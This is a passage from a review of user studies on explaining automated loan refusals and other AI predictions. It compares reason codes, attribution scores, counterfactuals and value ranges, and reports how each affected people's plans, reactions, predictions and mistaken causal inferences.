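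The size of the delay also depends on the design, because Upadhyay and colleagues built the unsuitable timetables so that following the counterfactual would take three semesters. They present the result as proof that counterfactuals can fail this way, but the experiment doesn't measure how often real advice conflicts with something the lender doesn't know. Participants also practised on two tasks and learned whether their plans had worked, which few loan applicants can do.

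The experiments had no group that planned without an explanation, so they do not show how much the reason codes helped. They also had no group that saw the model's full rule. Upadhyay and colleagues left this out deliberately because they assumed that institutions want to keep their models secret, but they acknowledge that access to the model would let people check any plan. They add that research which accepts this secrecy may end up favouring institutions.

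### More detail and more options

The second experiment showed attribution scores as bars whose lengths matched the model's weights. The bars ranked the skills in the same order as the reason codes, and also showed how much more important one skill was than another. This extra information did not significantly increase success. When the timetable did not suit the advice, plans took slightly longer with the bars than with the reason codes, and the difference was significant.

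Participants' comments suggest this happened because the bars drew more attention to the top skill, even when its courses came late. One participant explained that astronomy was "almost double the importance of the others so I took 2".

The bars described the model as a whole, whereas SHAP or LIME would give a refused borrower scores for a single decision. Because the model was a weighted sum, a longer bar always meant a larger gain per course, which SHAP scores for a single refusal don't guarantee. The experiment's conditions therefore favoured attribution, but the bars still brought no improvement over a plain ranking.

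The success rate was almost 16 percentage points higher with two counterfactuals than with reason codes. But plans were still slow when neither counterfactual suited the timetable, and some participants felt they had to follow one of the two. In the third experiment, some timetables suited only one of the counterfactuals. With those timetables, participants mostly picked the faster counterfactual, and their successful plans took 2.13 semesters on average, compared with 2.34 for reason codes.

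This supports the proposals described earlier to give people several routes to approval, as long as at least one route suits them.

### Reactions to a refusal letter

A lender may also care about how applicants feel about a refusal. Langer and Valera, in *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People’s Reactions to AI-based Decisions*, asked 138 people to imagine that AI systems at five banks had refused them a home loan. Each person read all five letters in random order:

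- One letter gave no explanation.
- Two named a feature as the reason, either an insufficient bank balance or an insufficient monthly income.
- Two suggested a change. They said that the applicant would have a higher chance of approval with 10% more income, or with a request for a loan 10% smaller.

After each letter, participants rated the bank and the decision from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings implied by the study's statistical models.

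| What people rated | No explanation | Letter named a feature | Letter suggested a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank as a place to apply | 2.04 | 2.72 | 3.10 |
| Fairness of the decision | 2.08 | 2.97 | 3.29 |
| Quality of the explanation | 1.69 | 2.90 | 3.32 |
| Fairness of the procedure | 2.42 | 3.08 | 3.18 |

All the differences between the columns are significant, so suggesting a change did improve reactions. But most of the improvement came from a few words such as "due to insufficient monthly income", which contain no attribution score or advice. People who want a reason may therefore be fairly satisfied with a simple one, at least when they are only imagining the refusal.

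The content of the advice also mattered. Participants thought it would be easier to ask for a smaller loan than to earn more, yet they rated the bank 0.20 points lower when it suggested a smaller loan. Langer and Valera think a bank that tells people to borrow less may be unattractive to someone who needs the money. They also mention an earlier study in which participants found it impolite to advise people to change jobs to raise their income.

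The comparison has several weaknesses. One letter mistakenly named the bank balance instead of the loan amount, so the two kinds of explanation did not cover the same features. The suggested changes also gave more information about the system, which might account for part of their advantage. And people who see five letters side by side may judge the one without a reason more harshly than someone who receives only that letter would.

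The ratings did not depend on whether the explanations were true. The letters promised only a "higher chance" of approval, and nobody followed the advice and reapplied. Langer and Valera warn that people who follow a bank's advice and are still refused may react particularly badly.

### Predicting what the system will do

Researchers often test understanding by asking people to predict a system's decisions. Warren and colleagues tested 127 people with an imaginary app that judged whether someone had drunk too much to drive. The app used the person's weight, gender, alcohol intake and drinking time, and whether their stomach was full. Participants predicted its decisions in 40 cases, seeing the correct answer after each, and then in another 40 without feedback.

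In the first 40 cases, one group also saw counterfactuals, for instance that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units of alcohol instead of 5. A second group saw causal explanations, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 5 units". A third group saw only the result.

The counterfactual group was right in 63.6% of all cases, the causal group in 61.4% and the group without explanations in 59.0%. Only the difference between the counterfactual group and the group without explanations was significant, at about four more correct answers out of 80. Counterfactuals therefore helped people understand the app slightly better.

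A person given the causal explanation does not learn what value would have been acceptable, like a loan applicant who is told that their debt ratio was 45% but not what the lender's limit is. A statement of the general rule would include that value, but Warren and colleagues did not test one. They found that people were better at judging cases by gender or a full stomach than by quantities such as weight. Accuracy improved during the study only for gender and a full stomach, whichever explanation people had seen. Lending decisions depend heavily on quantities, so applicants may find them harder to learn from.

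The form of a counterfactual can make a much larger difference. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) showed 252 people a series of loan refusals. Half saw counterfactuals with a single value for each feature, such as an income of $854. The other half saw ranges, such as an income between $412 and $1,013, and the model was guaranteed to approve any application within all the ranges.

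Participants then answered 12 questions of three kinds: which change would be most likely to lead to approval, whether the system would approve a new application, and which feature of an approved application could change least before the application lost approval. People given ranges got an average of 9.24 right, compared with 5.46 for those given single values.

Part of the reason is that ranges contain more information than single values. Someone who knows only that an income of $854 would have worked cannot be sure about $900. Many participants with single values assumed that an application close to the successful one would also succeed, which was not always true. Those with ranges could check whether each value was inside its range.

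For the refused applicant, the ranges would be the lender's two limits, so the result is encouraging for lenders willing to tell applicants their limits. However, the study used ranges from a more complicated model and did not test telling people the rule itself.

VanNostrand and colleagues also presented the explanations as tables, sentences or number lines. The format had no significant effect on understanding, but people took about eight minutes to answer the questions when given sentences and six when given number lines. Across the formats, 69 of the 252 participants were confused about why the system required particular values. Some of the suggested changes were odd, such as asking for a larger loan to get approval. One participant understood the refusal but wrote that "WHY those criteria are valid does not make sense". This participant was asking for a justification, which a better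 description of the change would not have provided.

Neither study included attribution scores. VanNostrand and colleagues describe earlier experiments that did. In one about college admissions, showing how much each feature had counted made people better at predicting the model's decisions, although they did not feel they understood the model better. In another, attributions improved people's understanding of a model that predicted reoffending about as much as counterfactuals did. People can therefore learn something about a model from attributions, but the internship experiments suggest that this need not lead to better plans.

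### Reading too much into an explanation

People can also draw conclusions that an explanation does not support. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 people four kinds of explanation for models that predicted disease risk. Most participants knew little or nothing about machine learning. For each explanation, they judged one statement that could be checked against it and one that could not, answering "true", "false" or "cannot infer".

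The table shows how often people judged the first kind of statement correctly.

| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Chart of the prediction for different values of two features | 85% |
| Importance of each feature to the whole model | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| The model itself, as a decision tree or an equation | 50% |

People did much worse on statements they could not check. For example, after seeing which features were most important, they had to judge whether increasing two of them would raise a person's predicted risk. An importance score does not show the direction of an effect, so the right answer was "cannot infer". People did best on such questions when they had a counterfactual, but even then only 39% were right, little better than guessing among the three answers.

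People who misread the importance scores were more confident than those who recognised what was missing. An applicant might make the same mistake with a list of reason codes and assume the first item is the best to change. With counterfactuals, the typical mistake was to conclude that the features mentioned were the most important.

Participants who were shown the model itself got only 50% of the answers right, even though the tree or equation contained everything needed to work out a prediction. This suggests that disclosure alone is not enough. However, Xuan and colleagues showed the whole model, and an equation with seven features is much harder to use than one rule with one limit. A lender that quotes only the rule behind a particular refusal gives the reader far less to work through.

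Another mistake is to assume that whatever changes an AI system's prediction also changes the outcome it predicts. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. An AI system had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. One group learned only this prediction. Another also read counterfactuals about nine factors, including his education and clothes. One was that the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. A control group heard nothing about an AI system.

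Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they would recommend each change as a way to earn more. Those who had read the counterfactuals gave significantly higher ratings than either other group. Yet compared with the people who had seen only the AI's prediction, they did not think the factors predicted salary any better. The counterfactuals seem to have made them treat predictors as causes.

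In a second experiment with 271 people, some participants also read a note saying that AI systems learn correlations and that their explanations do not identify causes. When given the note, people who read counterfactuals gave ratings no higher than those who saw only the prediction. A lender could add a similar sentence to its letters at almost no cost.

An applicant who only wants approval may not need to understand the causes involved, since changing the right value on file can be enough. A mistaken belief about causes matters when people take the advice as guidance on their finances. For example, if a lender's model favours people who hold several credit cards, opening another card might secure the loan without making the applicant any better able to repay it. The effect in Tešić and Hahn's first experiment was fairly small. Education and type of employer, which people already saw as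 causes of higher pay, showed no significant increase.

### Preference and performance

In all three internship experiments, most participants preferred another explanation to reason codes, even though reason codes had served the students best when the timetable caused problems. In the first experiment, 74% preferred the counterfactual. In the second, 76% preferred the attribution bars, and in the third, 75% preferred the two counterfactuals. They liked the exact numbers in the counterfactuals and found the bars quick to read. Those who preferred reason codes often said that these left them more freedom to choose.

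The contrast is less surprising because Upadhyay and colleagues left out the timetable when they asked for preferences. Participants saw a new CV and both explanations, without the complication that had made the other explanations slower. Applicants who compare sample letters are in much the same position, because they do not yet have to act on the advice.

Preferences also vary with the setting. Participants in Yurrita and colleagues' interviews, who imagined being accused of illegal letting, did not want numerical scores.

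Warren and colleagues found a similar gap. People who saw counterfactual explanations rated their satisfaction at an average of 27.8 out of 40, compared with 22.8 for those who saw causal explanations, but the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. People who received no explanation averaged 25.9, so they were at least as satisfied as those who saw causal explanations.

The clearest test used deliberately uninformative explanations. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the best age for fictional Americans to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. Each person first practised on ten cases. After each one, everyone saw the best age, and two of the three groups also received a comment from an AI agent. Everyone then took a test of ten more cases without help.

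One group's comments, such as that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual", contained no new information. The other group's comments gave a reason that also applied to other cases, for example that someone with a long lifespan should claim later because this increases the monthly payments.

| Comments during practice | Average error in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 years |
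| Empty | 3.05 years |
| Informative | 2.52 years |

People who received informative comments made significantly smaller errors than people who received empty ones. Their errors were not significantly smaller than those of people who received no comments (p = 0.073), but they earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy than both other groups. Yet the two groups that received comments were equally satisfied with the agent, within the margin Shymanski and colleagues had set of half a point on a seven-point scale.

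The task was to learn about pensions, so the results provide little evidence about how refused applicants would behave. Still, the informative comments taught people something by stating a general rule and the reason for it, without attribution scores or advice on reversing a decision.

People's own judgements are sometimes informative. In VanNostrand and colleagues' study, participants who felt they understood the loan system better and answered more confidently also tended to score higher. Together, these two measures accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. Much of this association may come from the ranges, which improved both understanding and confidence.

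In the pension study, people who made smaller errors were more satisfied with the practice session (r = −0.39 between satisfaction and error). Satisfaction with the agent was not significantly correlated with their errors (r = −0.07). A lender that asks applicants how much they like its explanations could therefore get good ratings without telling them anything useful.
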